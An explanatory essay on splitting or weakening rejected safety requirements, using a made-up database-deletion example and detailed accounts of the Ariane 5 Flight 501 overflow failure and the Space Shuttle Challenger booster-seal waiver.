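# Splitting a rejected safety requirement into parts that can be implemented, and what is lost

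## What it means to split a safety requirement

A safety requirement is something a system must do, or must never do, so that it causes no unacceptable harm. For example, train doors must stay closed while the train is moving. In *Safety-III*, the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson defines safety as freedom from unacceptable losses, and lets the system's stakeholders decide which losses are unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to such a loss, and most safety requirements forbid a hazard.

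Engineers, regulators, legislatures and companies write requirements of this kind. In AI, some appear in frontier safety frameworks, which are policies AI companies publish to set out the safeguards required for any of their models with a given dangerous capability.

When the people who have to meet a safety requirement reject it, they may still keep some of it by breaking it into smaller requirements or relaxing it. The original is the parent requirement, and each smaller requirement that keeps some of it is a part. The nine cases that follow are the overflow protection in Ariane 5's software, the Space Shuttle's booster seals, a car safety standard, a mine pump, secrecy in formal specifications, Anthropic's commitment to pause, outside evaluators' access to AI models, ChatGPT's responses about suicide, and California's AI safety legislation.

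### Why people refuse a requirement

Cost is the most obvious reason to reject a safety requirement. Hospital staff sometimes connect a tube for medication, oxygen or nutrition to the wrong line. A hospital could make this mistake physically impossible by buying tubes whose connectors fit only tubes of the same kind. But universal connectors are cheaper and more efficient, as Leveson notes, so a hospital may well reject the requirement.

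A safety requirement can also conflict with the system's purpose. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* gives the extreme example of a nuclear weapon, where the most effective protections against accidental detonation, short of not building the weapon, also make it less likely to detonate when needed. Air traffic control has a milder conflict, since keeping aircraft farther apart can mean handling fewer of them.

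Some requirements are unrealisable, which means that no system can satisfy them under every behaviour of its surroundings. *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, by the computer scientist Axel van Lamsweerde, lists several causes. The system may be unable to observe or control something the requirement mentions, or it may need to know the future. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* works through the example of an electronic handbrake that should release exactly when the driver wants to start. No sensor can detect what the driver wants, so the designers have to use something measurable instead, such as a rise in motor speed.

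### Five responses

Suppose a hospital refuses the requirement that nobody can connect a tube to the wrong line. It has several ways to go on.

Decomposition replaces the parent requirement with parts that, together with stated assumptions, should guarantee it. The hospital could require different connector shapes for medication, oxygen and nutrition, and assume that no adapters are available. Weakening changes a requirement so that it allows behaviour it used to forbid. If the hospital requires only training and checklists that make misconnections rare, it allows some misconnections.

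The hospital could instead make the requirement conditional and apply it only in intensive care. This is also logically weaker, since it allows misconnections on every other ward, but anyone who reads the condition can see which wards are unprotected. Postponing the requirement keeps its wording but allows misconnections until the new date. A waiver keeps the requirement in force but records a decision by a named person with authority to proceed even though the system does not meet it.

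Only decomposition is meant to keep the whole parent requirement. The other responses deliberately give something up and so add to the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the adopted measures. Leveson ranks measures accordingly, with eliminating a hazard first, making it rarer second, and limiting the damage third. She adds that tolerating misconnections may eventually cost a hospital more than the special connectors would have.

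Adding a condition to a safety requirement is sometimes the right answer. Train doors must open only when the train has stopped at a platform, but they must also open anywhere for an evacuation. *Engineering a Safer World* reconciles these contradictory safety requirements by adding "unless emergency exists" to the platform rule and letting people open the doors anywhere once the train has stopped.

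### The test of a sound decomposition

Call the parent R, the parts C1 to Cn, and the assumptions A. An assumption is a claim about the surroundings or the users that must hold for the parts to guarantee the parent. The decomposition is sound if

(C1 and C2 and … and Cn and A) implies R.

If every part and every assumption holds, the parent requirement must hold too. Requirements engineers call the reasoning behind such a claim a satisfaction argument. It depends on distinguishing what people want to be true of the world, what the machine must do, and what is true of the world regardless of the machine. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out this distinction in their 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering".

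Van Lamsweerde adds two conditions. The parts and the known facts must not contradict one another, because contradictory statements imply everything, including R, so a contradictory decomposition would always pass. Each part must also be necessary, meaning that the implication no longer holds if that part is removed.

The same notation can be used to distinguish refinement from weakening. Refinement replaces a specification with a more detailed one that allows no behaviour the first one forbade, so the new specification implies the old one. Spichkova (2014) explains in *Refinement-Based Specification* that after any number of such steps, an engineer need only show that the last specification refines the first. In weakening, the original requirement R implies the weakened version R′, but R′ does not imply R.

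If the parts and assumptions together imply R, then wherever the assumptions hold, the parts forbid everything R forbids. A sound decomposition may therefore help a team that rejected R because of how it would have to build it, since the decomposition can offer a mechanism that is easier to build or give each component a job it can do. It doesn't help a team that rejected R because R forbids something the team wants to do, since every sound decomposition forbids that too. If a replacement removes this second team's objection, it is either weaker than R or relies on an assumption that fails in exactly the cases at issue.

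Assumptions need their own scrutiny, partly because negotiation does not change facts. Van Lamsweerde points out that a team can negotiate what the software must do, but not whether a car's air conditioner raises the motor speed. Assumptions about people pose a different problem. For example, "Passengers leave the train when the doors open at their destination" prescribes behaviour that no door controller can enforce.

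### How a decomposition fails

A split may leave out a necessary part. In an example from van Lamsweerde, a train on one block of track must eventually reach the next block. Two parts are not enough to guarantee this: the signal eventually turns to "go", and a train that is on its block when the signal shows "go" moves on to the next. A tool called FAUST shows the gap by finding a sequence of events in which both parts hold but the parent fails, because the train goes back to the previous block. The missing part is that the train waits where it is until it can move on. FAUST searches only sequences up to a chosen length, so finding no such sequence does not prove that the parts are sufficient.

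Even when the parts logically imply the parent requirement, a split can fail because it rests on a false assumption. The handbrake's designers assumed that rising motor speed meant the driver wanted to start. On a hot day the air conditioner also raises the motor speed, so the brake can release when the driver doesn't want to start. Van Lamsweerde suspects that the same kind of error was behind a serious incident at Warsaw airport, where an Airbus A320 landed in the rain. The braking logic may have relied on the wheels turning whenever the plane moves along the runway, but on a wet runway they can skid without turning. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe a similar landing in which the software treated the aircraft as still airborne and blocked the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after touchdown. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill. Assumptions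 that were once true can also become false. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, observes that most accidents result from changes in the assumptions on which designers based a system's safety.

The parts of a split requirement may interact. When a lithium-ion battery malfunctions on an aircraft, one system is meant to open valves and draw the smoke away from the cabin. In a 2013 incident that Leveson and Thomas describe, the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system, so the valves could not move. In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the ground controller and TCAS, an on-board collision-avoidance system, gave the pilots conflicting advice. Both were there to keep aircraft apart, and *Engineering a Safer World* suggests a rule for which advice pilots should follow. Strictly speaking, interactions are another case of a false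 assumption, that each part behaves the same with the others as it does alone, but they deserve separate mention because hardly anyone writes that assumption down.

Finally, the property may belong only to the whole system, arising from how its parts fit together. Every part can then pass its own inspection while the system lacks the property. Leveson's central claim is that safety is this kind of property.

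### Leveson's argument that safety belongs to the whole

*Engineering a Safer World* describes safety as "a system property, not a component property". An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a bench, but its safety depends on the plant around it, and the book calls statements about the valve's safety meaningless without that context.

The argument starts from a method that works well elsewhere. To find the weight of a complicated object, weigh the pieces and add. Leveson and Thomas give the conditions under which this kind of analysis works:

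- each part operates independently;
- each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole;
- no feedback loops or other indirect interactions connect the parts;
- engineers can examine interactions two at a time and combine the results.

Weight meets all of these conditions. Leveson argues that tightly coupled systems full of software and people seldom do. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensors were meant to signal touchdown so that the software could shut off the descent engines. Unfolding the legs also set off false signals. This was expected behaviour for such sensors, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements. Although no component had broken, the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

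A safety requirement can still be split. In *Engineering a Safer World*, engineers refine system-level constraints and allocate them to components. But they cannot discover the system's hazards by studying components one at a time. Someone who studies an automatic door alone will conclude that it must not close on people, but cannot tell whether it should open on request. In a building it should, because of fire, but on a train that could kill someone.

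The implication test holds up against Leveson's argument because it applies to the parts jointly and includes their surroundings through A. But the test is only as good as A, and van Lamsweerde himself describes completeness as relative to the known properties of the domain. How much engineers can know remains in dispute. Leveson is pessimistic because she thinks software has made systems so complex that designers are less and less able to predict all the interactions. Her accident histories establish that parts that work properly can together cause a disaster, but not how often this happens when someone has carefully checked the decomposition.

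Guillerm, Demmou and Sadou (2012), in *Information model for model driven safety requirements management of complex systems*, conclude that engineers should state safety requirements for the system as well as for its subsystems. Engineers can then still test against the original requirement after splitting it into parts.

### Passing requirements down and tracing them back up

Large projects keep records that link each requirement to the parts it was split into. In flow-down, engineers divide each requirement among subsystems, and then among the components of each subsystem. To get from a part back to its parent requirement, they rely on bidirectional traceability, which NASA's *Requirements Management* defines as the ability to trace any requirement both to its parent and to its children. INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, points out that the link means "satisfies"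 in one direction and "satisfied by" in the other.

NASA tells engineers to record the links between parent and child requirements, usually in a matrix, and to have someone check, independently if possible, that the children fully address the parent. If they don't, another requirement has to cover what is missing. If a requirement has no parent and the engineers didn't adopt it deliberately, either the tracing is wrong or the requirement is "gold plating" and should be removed. Once the project has formally reviewed its requirements, a control board must assess how any change would affect cost, performance and safety before approving it. Guillerm and colleagues propose following the links to see how a changed requirement affects the safety of the system. NASA's software handbook adds that two-way tracing makes people less likely to misinterpret requirements as they refine them.

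Still, a link in the matrix records only that somebody believes a part serves the parent, so the matrix looks the same whether or not the implication holds.

### An invented example: deleting customer data

Imagine a company with a program that cleans up its customer database. The safety requirement is that the program deletes no customer data without human approval. The engineers object that waiting for approval makes the clean-up too slow, and the managers refuse the requirement. In its place they adopt three parts:

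- the program writes every deletion to a log;
- a person approves any deletion of more than 1,000 records;
- the company backs up the database once a day.

All three trace to the parent, but they don't imply it, because the parent can fail while all three hold. A single unapproved deletion of one record violates the parent but none of the three.

The gap is much larger than one record, because the threshold applies to each deletion separately. If the program makes 100 deletions of 999 records each, none exceeds 1,000, so 99,900 records disappear without anyone's approval, even though the log is complete and the backup ran on time. Since no part limits the number of deletions, the program could empty the database this way.

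This can happen even when every part of the system works as designed. Programmers often split a large deletion into batches so that it does not block other users of the database. If a programmer picks a batch size of 999 for that reason, a clean-up of 99,900 records never triggers the approval rule.

The backup only partly limits the damage. If it runs at midnight and the program deletes the records at 23:59 the following evening, the company can restore the copy from the previous midnight, but it loses almost a full day of data that customers have added to those records since. The log can't be used to recover that data if it lists only which records were deleted and not what was in them. There are also unstated assumptions that the backup is readable and that somebody notices the loss before the company overwrites the last good copy.

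The managers have therefore adopted a weaker requirement. Human approval would have stopped a bad deletion beforehand, while the log and the backup only help afterwards. With them, the company can find out which records the program deleted and, if the backup works, recover whatever it contained when it was last made.

A running total would close much of the gap. If the program needs approval for any deletion that would take the day's unapproved total past 1,000 records, small clean-ups stay fast, but a second batch of 999 has to wait for approval. This is still weaker than the parent requirement, though someone with the authority to accept the risk might reasonably do so. The record of that decision should state that the program may delete up to 1,000 records a day without approval, and that the company may be unable to restore up to a day of changes to those records.

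## Ariane 5: overflow protection for four of seven variables

The managers in the database example knew that they had settled for less than the original requirement. The engineers who designed the guidance software for the European rocket Ariane 4 also left out part of a protection, but they had an argument that the missing part would never matter, and on Ariane 4 it never did. On 4 June 1996 almost the same software flew on the first Ariane 5, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the launch sequence. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, puts the loss at 1.9 billion francs (about $370 million) and the delay to the programme at a year.

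The European Space Agency and the French space agency CNES appointed a board of inquiry, which reported on 19 July. Nearly everything outsiders know about the case comes from its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

### The inertial reference system

An inertial reference system measures which way a rocket is pointing and how it is moving. It contains laser gyroscopes, accelerometers and a small computer that calculates angles and velocities from their readings. The rocket's main computer uses these figures to swivel the engine nozzles, which steers the rocket. Ariane 5 carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it on standby so the main computer could switch to it if the active unit failed.

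In the conversion relevant here, the unit's computer turns a 64-bit floating-point number, which can be enormous, into a 16-bit signed integer, which can only be a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767. A value too large to fit causes an operand error, an exception that interrupts the program. Programmers can protect a conversion by adding instructions that handle such values, for example by substituting the largest number that fits.

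If an unprotected conversion overflowed, the unit's general rule for exceptions required it to report the failure to the main computer, save a record of it and shut down its own processor. The unit could not usefully restart in flight, because working out the rocket's orientation again after a shutdown is too difficult, so a single overflow could disable it for the rest of the flight.

### Why three variables stayed unprotected

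The parent requirement is that no number conversion may stop the unit's computer. The obvious way to meet it is to protect every conversion that could overflow, but protective instructions take up processor time, and the project had capped the computer's workload at 80 percent. Nuseibeh (1997) describes this in *Ariane 5* as a conflict between requirements for robustness and processor load.

It is hard to judge how severe the conflict was, because the Inquiry Board neither explains the 80% limit nor reports how much load the missing protections would have added. Le Lann asks "Why 80%?" and supposes that the limit was meant to ensure calculations finished on time.

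The engineers analysed every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables whose conversion might cause an operand error. They protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they reasoned that each value was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. One of the three was the horizontal bias (BH), which indicates how precisely the unit is aligned and depends on the horizontal velocity the unit senses. Project partners at several contractual levels jointly agreed to the decision.

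In the notation of the previous section, the four protections are C1 to C4, and A is the assumption that the other three variables always stay small enough to convert. If the analysis found every conversion at risk, then

(C1 and C2 and C3 and C4 and A) implies R.

So the decomposition was sound, and in theory it lost nothing. It also saved processor time, but it made the parent requirement depend on A.

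### An assumption that held on Ariane 4

Because of Ariane 4's path and speed, BH could not reach the limit during the first 40 seconds of flight, and the Inquiry Board found the margin adequate. Ariane 5 accelerates harder at the start, and its horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast.

It is less clear whether the engineers knew that their argument depended on the trajectory. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, say that the analysis was right for Ariane 4, and that engineers who have proved that a condition cannot happen need not check for it. But the Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. It concluded that, when the engineers made the decision, they had not analysed or fully understood what values BH could take after lift-off. If so, they had not proved their assumption, although it was true of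 Ariane 4. Nuseibeh calls the decision correct when it was made, which is fair given the result but gives the engineers' reasoning too much credit.

The source code contained the four protections but did not refer to any justification for leaving the other three variables unprotected. Jézéquel and Meyer say that an obscure part of a document did state that the horizontal bias had to fit into 16 bits. Ken Garlington, a developer of flight-control software at Lockheed Martin, finds the official account ambiguous on whether any document stated this clearly (*Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, 1997). The Inquiry Board wrote that, because there was so much documentation, the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review".

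The inertial unit's specification was the natural place for a warning, but it listed no restrictions on use arising from the unit's implementation, so it didn't mention the limit on BH. The partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the specification, and a reader would have needed that data to work out whether Ariane 5 would exceed the limit.

### Flight 501

When the calculation overflowed, it no longer served any purpose. BH comes from the alignment function, which works out the directions of gravity and north while the rocket stands still on the launch pad. Once the rocket moves, the function treats the movement as sensor error, so its results are meaningless.

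Ariane 4 kept the alignment function running in case the countdown stopped in its last few seconds. The launch team could then restart the countdown without a new alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more, and might still catch a short launch window. The function ran for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, long enough for the ground equipment to take back control. This feature was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have common software. The Inquiry Board presumes they thought it unwise to change something that worked.

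The times below count from the command to ignite the main engine.

| Time in seconds | Event |
| --- | --- |
| −3 | The units enter flight mode and the alignment function keeps running |
| about 7 | The rocket lifts off |
| 36.7 | BH exceeds the 16-bit limit in the standby unit, which shuts down |
| about 36.75 | The active unit shuts down for the same reason |
| 39 | The rocket starts to break up and destroys itself |
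| 47 | The alignment function would have stopped |

When the active unit failed, it sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer could not switch to the standby unit, which had the same software and had already stopped. To correct a deviation that had not occurred, the main computer swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air separated the boosters from the main stage, which set off the self-destruct system. Searchers recovered both units, and the data in the units' memories confirmed this sequence.

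The overflow did not have to destroy the rocket. The Inquiry Board says the decision to shut down the processor "finally proved fatal". Shutting down made sense for a random hardware fault, after which a healthy standby unit can take over. But it made each unprotected conversion far more dangerous than if the unit had carried on with its best estimate.

### The tests that left out the trajectory

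Testing could have revealed that A was false even if nobody remembered A. The supplier rigorously tested the unit under environmental conditions beyond those Ariane 5 was likely to impose, but nobody tested it with Ariane 5's countdown, flight sequence and trajectory. This could have been done on the ground, using a turntable to imitate the rocket's rotation and simulated signals in place of the accelerometers. According to the Inquiry Board, such a test would have exposed the failure. The main reason nobody ran one is that the specification didn't include the trajectory, so the supplier wasn't required to test against it.

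The other chance came when engineers simulated complete flights with much of the real equipment connected. They had planned to include the inertial units and feed them artificial signals, but in 1992 the project decided to use software models of the units instead. One reason was that the test electronics could not match the precision of the real sensors. Another was that equipment-level tests should be enough to qualify the units fully.

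The Inquiry Board accepts the arguments for this change as technically valid but thinks a less precise simulation with the real units would have been better. Each level of testing was supposed to check what the previous level could not, but the system tests relied on the equipment tests, which had never included the Ariane 5 trajectory. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual flight data, and it failed in the same way.

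### Would a contract have prevented it?

Jézéquel and Meyer call the accident a "reuse specification error". Their remedy is design by contract, a method in which programmers write into each piece of software the conditions that its users must meet. The method is built into Eiffel, a programming language that Meyer designed. Under it, the routine that converted BH would have included the condition `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`, and anyone reusing the routine on Ariane 5 would have had to check that the condition still held. Jézéquel and Meyer conclude that this would "probably" have prevented the crash.

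They doubt the condition would have helped during the flight, because the project would probably have switched such checks off to stay within the limit on processor load. Even with the checks on, a violated condition would have raised an exception, and the unit's rule was to shut down on any exception. Their case depends mostly on reviewers, who they think would have checked every condition against the new rocket.

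Garlington doubts that this would have happened. The engineers considered an overflow improbable, so they might never have written the condition. They might also have written it wrongly, as Jézéquel and Meyer did even with hindsight. Their condition checks an integer, but the error occurred earlier, while the computer was converting a floating-point number into an integer. Their condition also has no lower limit, although a large enough negative number would cause the same error.

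Garlington's best argument is that a reviewer could not have discovered that BH would exceed its maximum without knowing Ariane 5's trajectory, which the partners had deliberately left out of the unit's specification. The rocket's prime contractor had the data but had taken part in the decision to omit it. Tests without the trajectory would not have violated the condition either, while an integrated test with it would have exposed the fault without any change to the code.

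Jézéquel replied on a web page that also includes a comment by Robert Dewar, a strong advocate of Ada, the language of the failed software. Dewar objected that almost any extra care at this point would have avoided the crash, so the crash is poor evidence for one particular language. Jézéquel conceded that contracts are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, but he considered it necessary to check a component's specification before using it in a new context.

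Garlington is more convincing about what would probably have happened on this project. A written limit on BH is of little use to someone who cannot find out what BH will be. But a test with the right trajectory covers only the flights that somebody thinks of simulating, and a pass does not show which features of the flight the result depends on. The Inquiry Board asked both for every restriction on the use of equipment to be made explicit and for trajectory data to be included in the specifications and test requirements.

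Le Lann rejects the official diagnosis of a software error and blames the engineering of the system as a whole. Nobody had specified that alignment should end at lift-off, and programmers could not be expected to guess it. He also suggests that the main computer could have checked the incoming data, which would have kept the inertial units within their 80 percent workload target. Such a check might have stopped the main computer from steering by diagnostic data, but with both units shut down, it would have had no correct data to use instead.

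His point about alignment is stronger. Switching the function off at lift-off removes this overflow and reduces the load on the processor, so the conflict over BH was avoidable in flight. Leveson ranks this kind of measure first because it eliminates the hazard. Le Lann notes in *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5* that the next two Ariane 5 rockets flew with the function off after lift-off. Switching it off would not have helped if the false assumption had been about a variable that the unit did need in flight.

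### The lost assumption

Ariane 5 inherited the four protections intact, but the project lost the assumption that had made four enough. *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016) points out that the Ariane 4 code had no mechanism to store, inspect or validate that assumption. The partners' agreement to leave three variables unprotected was something like a waiver, since people with authority had approved it, but nothing in the code recorded the conditions under which the approval was valid.

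The unit's specification could have included a one-sentence warning: "Do not use this unit on a rocket whose horizontal bias can exceed the 16-bit limit while the alignment function is running." The warning would have used no processor time. Nuseibeh considers the failure one of risk management, because nobody reviewed a risky decision when the requirements changed. The warning would have been a reason to review that decision, provided that somebody also supplied Ariane 5's trajectory.

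The space agencies promised to act on all the recommendations. The measures in ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) include switching off alignment after lift-off, ending the processor shutdown, and simulating real trajectories on the unit's electronics. The agencies also promised to tell the people responsible for the whole rocket how each piece of equipment behaves, and to tell its makers how the rocket would use it. The Inquiry Board wanted future reviews to include participants from outside the project, who should examine the substance of the arguments rather than check that the verifications had been done.

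## The Space Shuttle booster seals: a redundancy requirement waived

NASA had documented the weakness in the Space Shuttle's booster seals, whereas the people who reused Ariane 4's guidance unit did not know what its missing protections depended on. In December 1982 NASA engineers recorded in an official list of critical parts that one leaking seal in a booster rocket could destroy the Shuttle and kill the crew. Three months later NASA waived the requirement for a working backup seal. On 28 January 1986 a booster seal failed on the Shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

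The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission, reconstructed the decisions from memos, test reports and testimony.

### The joint and its two O-rings

Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. Where two cases met, the rim of one fitted into a slot in the other, and two rubber O-rings closed the gap. Putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from the rubber. When the motor ignited, pressure would push the first ring, called the primary, into the gap and seal it. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring was meant to seal the joint in the same way.

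The manufacturer, Thiokol, had based the joint on the Air Force's Titan III rocket. Titan had one O-ring per joint, but its insulation fitted so tightly that the ring did not have to take the full force of the gas. The Shuttle's O-rings had only putty in front of them and had to take that full force.

The parent requirement comes from NASA's programme requirements of June 1977. Almost every subsystem had to be at least "fail-safe", which meant that the mission could still end successfully if the subsystem suffered a failure. For the booster joint, the secondary ring had to hold if the primary one failed.

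NASA also gave each part a criticality class. Criticality 1 meant that the part had no backup and its failure alone could cause the loss of the vehicle or a life. Criticality 1R meant that the part had a backup, so the same loss could occur only if both failed.

### The joint opens under pressure

In 1977 engineers tested a booster case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The metal parts of the joint bent away from each other by up to 0.052 inches (1.3 mm), which loosened their grip on the O-rings. The engineers called this movement "joint rotation". Thiokol had calculated that pressure would close the joint.

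Thiokol did not expect it to cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. He reported in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, and recommended a redesign. He also drafted two memos that his branch chief signed. The second, in January 1979, warned that the secondary ring could separate completely from the surface it was meant to seal. The branch chief apparently never got an answer.

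By 1980 some people at NASA weren't sure that the requirement existed. A review committee, citing a telephone conference, wrote that it understood the second ring was mainly for testing the first and that "redundancy is not a requirement". George Hardy, a former manager of the booster project, later testified that this was "totally foreign" to him, because the design had to provide redundancy.

On 24 November 1980 NASA classified the joint as 1R, the category for critical parts with a backup. In the same entry, it noted that nobody could verify that the second ring would seal above about 40 percent of maximum pressure. The joint therefore had one dependable ring and a second that might work only in the first moments after ignition. Nobody had to accept this risk formally, because a 1R joint met the redundancy requirement.

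### The waiver of 1983

On the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody mentioned it at the headquarters review before the next flight.

New tests in 1982 finally convinced Marshall's managers that joint rotation could disable the secondary ring. On 17 December they changed the joint's classification to Criticality 1 and listed the effect of a leak as loss of the mission, vehicle and crew. They justified keeping the design by citing Titan's record with a single ring and tests in which the primary ring sealed. When they analyzed the secondary ring, they considered the joint's dimensions but not how cold affects rubber.

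A Criticality 1 joint was not fail-safe, so it needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior official at NASA headquarters, signed it on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two other officials told the Commission that NASA approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead. Weeks denied the connection and said the boosters had seemed "one of the least worrisome things" in the programme.

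The joint was originally required to survive the failure of one ring. The waiver weakened this requirement by replacing it with an assumption that the primary ring would not fail. NASA recorded the change properly, in that anyone who read the list could see what a leak would do.

Yet some managers who accepted the change did not really believe that the joint lacked redundancy. Glynn Lunney, who ran the Shuttle programme, testified that he still expected two working seals except when an unlucky combination of manufacturing tolerances left the joint too loose. Neither the list nor the waiver included that qualification. Documents at both Marshall and Thiokol still listed the joint as 1R. In February 1985, almost two years after NASA had waived the redundancy requirement, a headquarters review accepted seal damage partly because of "redundancy".

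### More damage, and a launch constraint

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had originally expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. After a flight in February 1984 damaged two more of them, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. NASA therefore decided to keep flying and accept some erosion, with a margin of about five percent.

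One of the safety checks made the erosion more likely. Before each flight, technicians blew air between the two rings to see whether they leaked. They had raised the test pressure because putty could hide a faulty ring at lower pressures, but the stronger blast made holes in the putty, and these holes focused hot gas on the primary ring. In the first nine flights, inspectors found a damaged ring in only one of the joints between cases. After the test pressure for those joints rose to 200 pounds per square inch, they found damage or escaping gas there on more than half the flights.

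In January 1985 a Shuttle launched with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. Gas got past primary rings in both boosters, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. Thiokol then tested how quickly the rubber sprang back as a gap opened. At 100°F (38°C) the rubber stayed in contact with the metal, and at 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

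In June 1985 inspectors found worse damage on a booster that had flown in April. A primary ring in the nozzle joint had never sealed and had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The backup ring had also eroded, but it held.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded by imposing a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, the problem then blocked each launch until someone solved it or gave good reason to think it would not occur on that flight. Mulloy then lifted the constraint himself for six flights in a row. He argued that the earlier, weaker leak test had missed a bad ring and that the stronger one would catch such a ring.

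The constraint applied only to the nozzle joint, where the secondary ring had just worked. The joints between the cases had no constraint, although NASA had already declared their secondary rings unreliable. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the erosion analysis was wrong for one kind of joint, it should at least have been suspect for the other. Mulloy again cited the leak test.

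In December 1985 Thiokol, at Marshall's request, proposed closing the O-ring problems in the tracking system, even though its engineers were still looking for a fix. Mulloy said he rejected the proposal, but someone marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, so the last review before Challenger's launch did not treat it as open.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January the forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the primary ring and delay its sealing, and that joint rotation might disable the secondary ring in the meantime. They recommended not launching unless the rings were at 53°F or warmer.

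According to the Commission, Marshall's managers objected strongly on a conference call that evening. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might keep the Shuttle from flying until April. Hardy said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers left the call for half an hour, overruled their engineers and came back in favour of launching.

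Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, had first presented the recommendation to wait. During the break his boss asked him to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that a motor was ready, but that night the company was trying to prove that the motor would fail, and couldn't.

Nobody on the call realised how informative their data were. The managers looked only at flights with damaged rings, which had launched at 53 to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. Across the full set of flights, rings were damaged on all four launched at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty launched at 66°F or above.

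The arguments for launching also contradicted each other. Mulloy relied on the 1982 reasoning that the primary ring would be enough by itself. Thiokol's managers relied partly on the secondary ring to seal if the primary failed, although the waiver existed because the secondary ring might not seal.

Joseph Kilminster signed the recommendation for Thiokol, and Mulloy and his manager, Stanley Reinartz, accepted it for Marshall. Reinartz decided not to tell the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich. Mulloy testified that no waiver was needed because NASA had no launch rule about joint temperature. The next morning the joints were about 31°F. The Commission concluded that the seals between the two lower segments of the right booster failed.

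### Blocked warnings or normalised deviance?

The Commission held that the people who decided to launch knew too little, and that they would probably have waited if they had known more. Aldrich and Jesse Moore, who had final authority over the launch, both testified that they had not heard of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would have stopped the launch had he known about the 53-degree limit. People naturally say such things after an accident, but the documents support their account of what they knew. The readiness papers for the flight, a stack several inches thick, did not mention the O-ring problem.

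The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave another explanation, the normalisation of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published ten years after the accident. People study a departure from what they expected, judge it acceptable, and then use it as the standard for judging the next one. In her account, Marshall's managers followed NASA's procedures and did not knowingly break rules or risk lives to keep to a schedule, but the amount of damage they considered normal gradually increased.

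The evidence from before 1986 mostly favours Vaughan. The accepted erosion rose from none to 0.090 inches, and flights continued even after erosion of 0.171 inches. Engineers usually supplied an analysis, and managers reviewed it. Some warnings also reached NASA headquarters. On 19 August 1985, Marshall and Thiokol briefed headquarters on every known instance of erosion and said that the lack of a good backup in the joints between cases was "most critical", but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission found the briefing detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight, so better communication might not have been sufficient.

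But Vaughan's account is too generous if it means everyone followed the rules. NASA required project managers to report launch constraints to the programme manager, Aldrich, who did not know about this one. The Commission also described much of the drift before Vaughan did. One of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared the decisions to "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe flight made people more willing to lower their standards for the next.

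I would not choose one explanation for the whole case.

 

Thiokol's engineers had identified a specific danger and proposed a specific limit, but Reinartz kept both from the people above him. This blocked warning is a better explanation than normalisation for the launch that morning, though normalisation better explains why the Shuttle was still flying with this joint in 1986.

### How NASA now handles a requirement that a project cannot meet

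NASA's main rules for running space flight projects are in NPR 7120.5F. NASA (2024) reissued it as an interim directive for one year from 9 December, and NASA's list of directives gives NPR 7120.5F itself an end date of 3 August 2026. The description below follows the interim version.

Tailoring means adjusting a requirement, or seeking relief from it, to suit a project. NASA calls this "both accepted and expected". Each project fills in a compliance matrix, which shows how it meets each requirement and which office may approve a waiver. The project sends a copy to the Office of the Chief Engineer, so people outside the project can see which requirements it has not met. NASA leaves the decision on some requirements to its regional centres. NASA Ames' *Project Management for Space Flight Systems* (2025) sets out who decides at Ames. A separate directive covers relief from safety and mission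 assurance requirements.

NASA also separates the people who run projects from those responsible for engineering, safety and health standards. The second group includes the technical authorities, whom the project does not fund. They must agree that any residual safety risk is acceptable before the project manager formally accepts it. If the risk is to human life, the people who will take it, or their representative, must also consent.

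Anyone who thinks a decision is seriously wrong can file a formal dissent, which sends the disagreement to the next level of management. The current rules add a faster way to escalate urgent cases.

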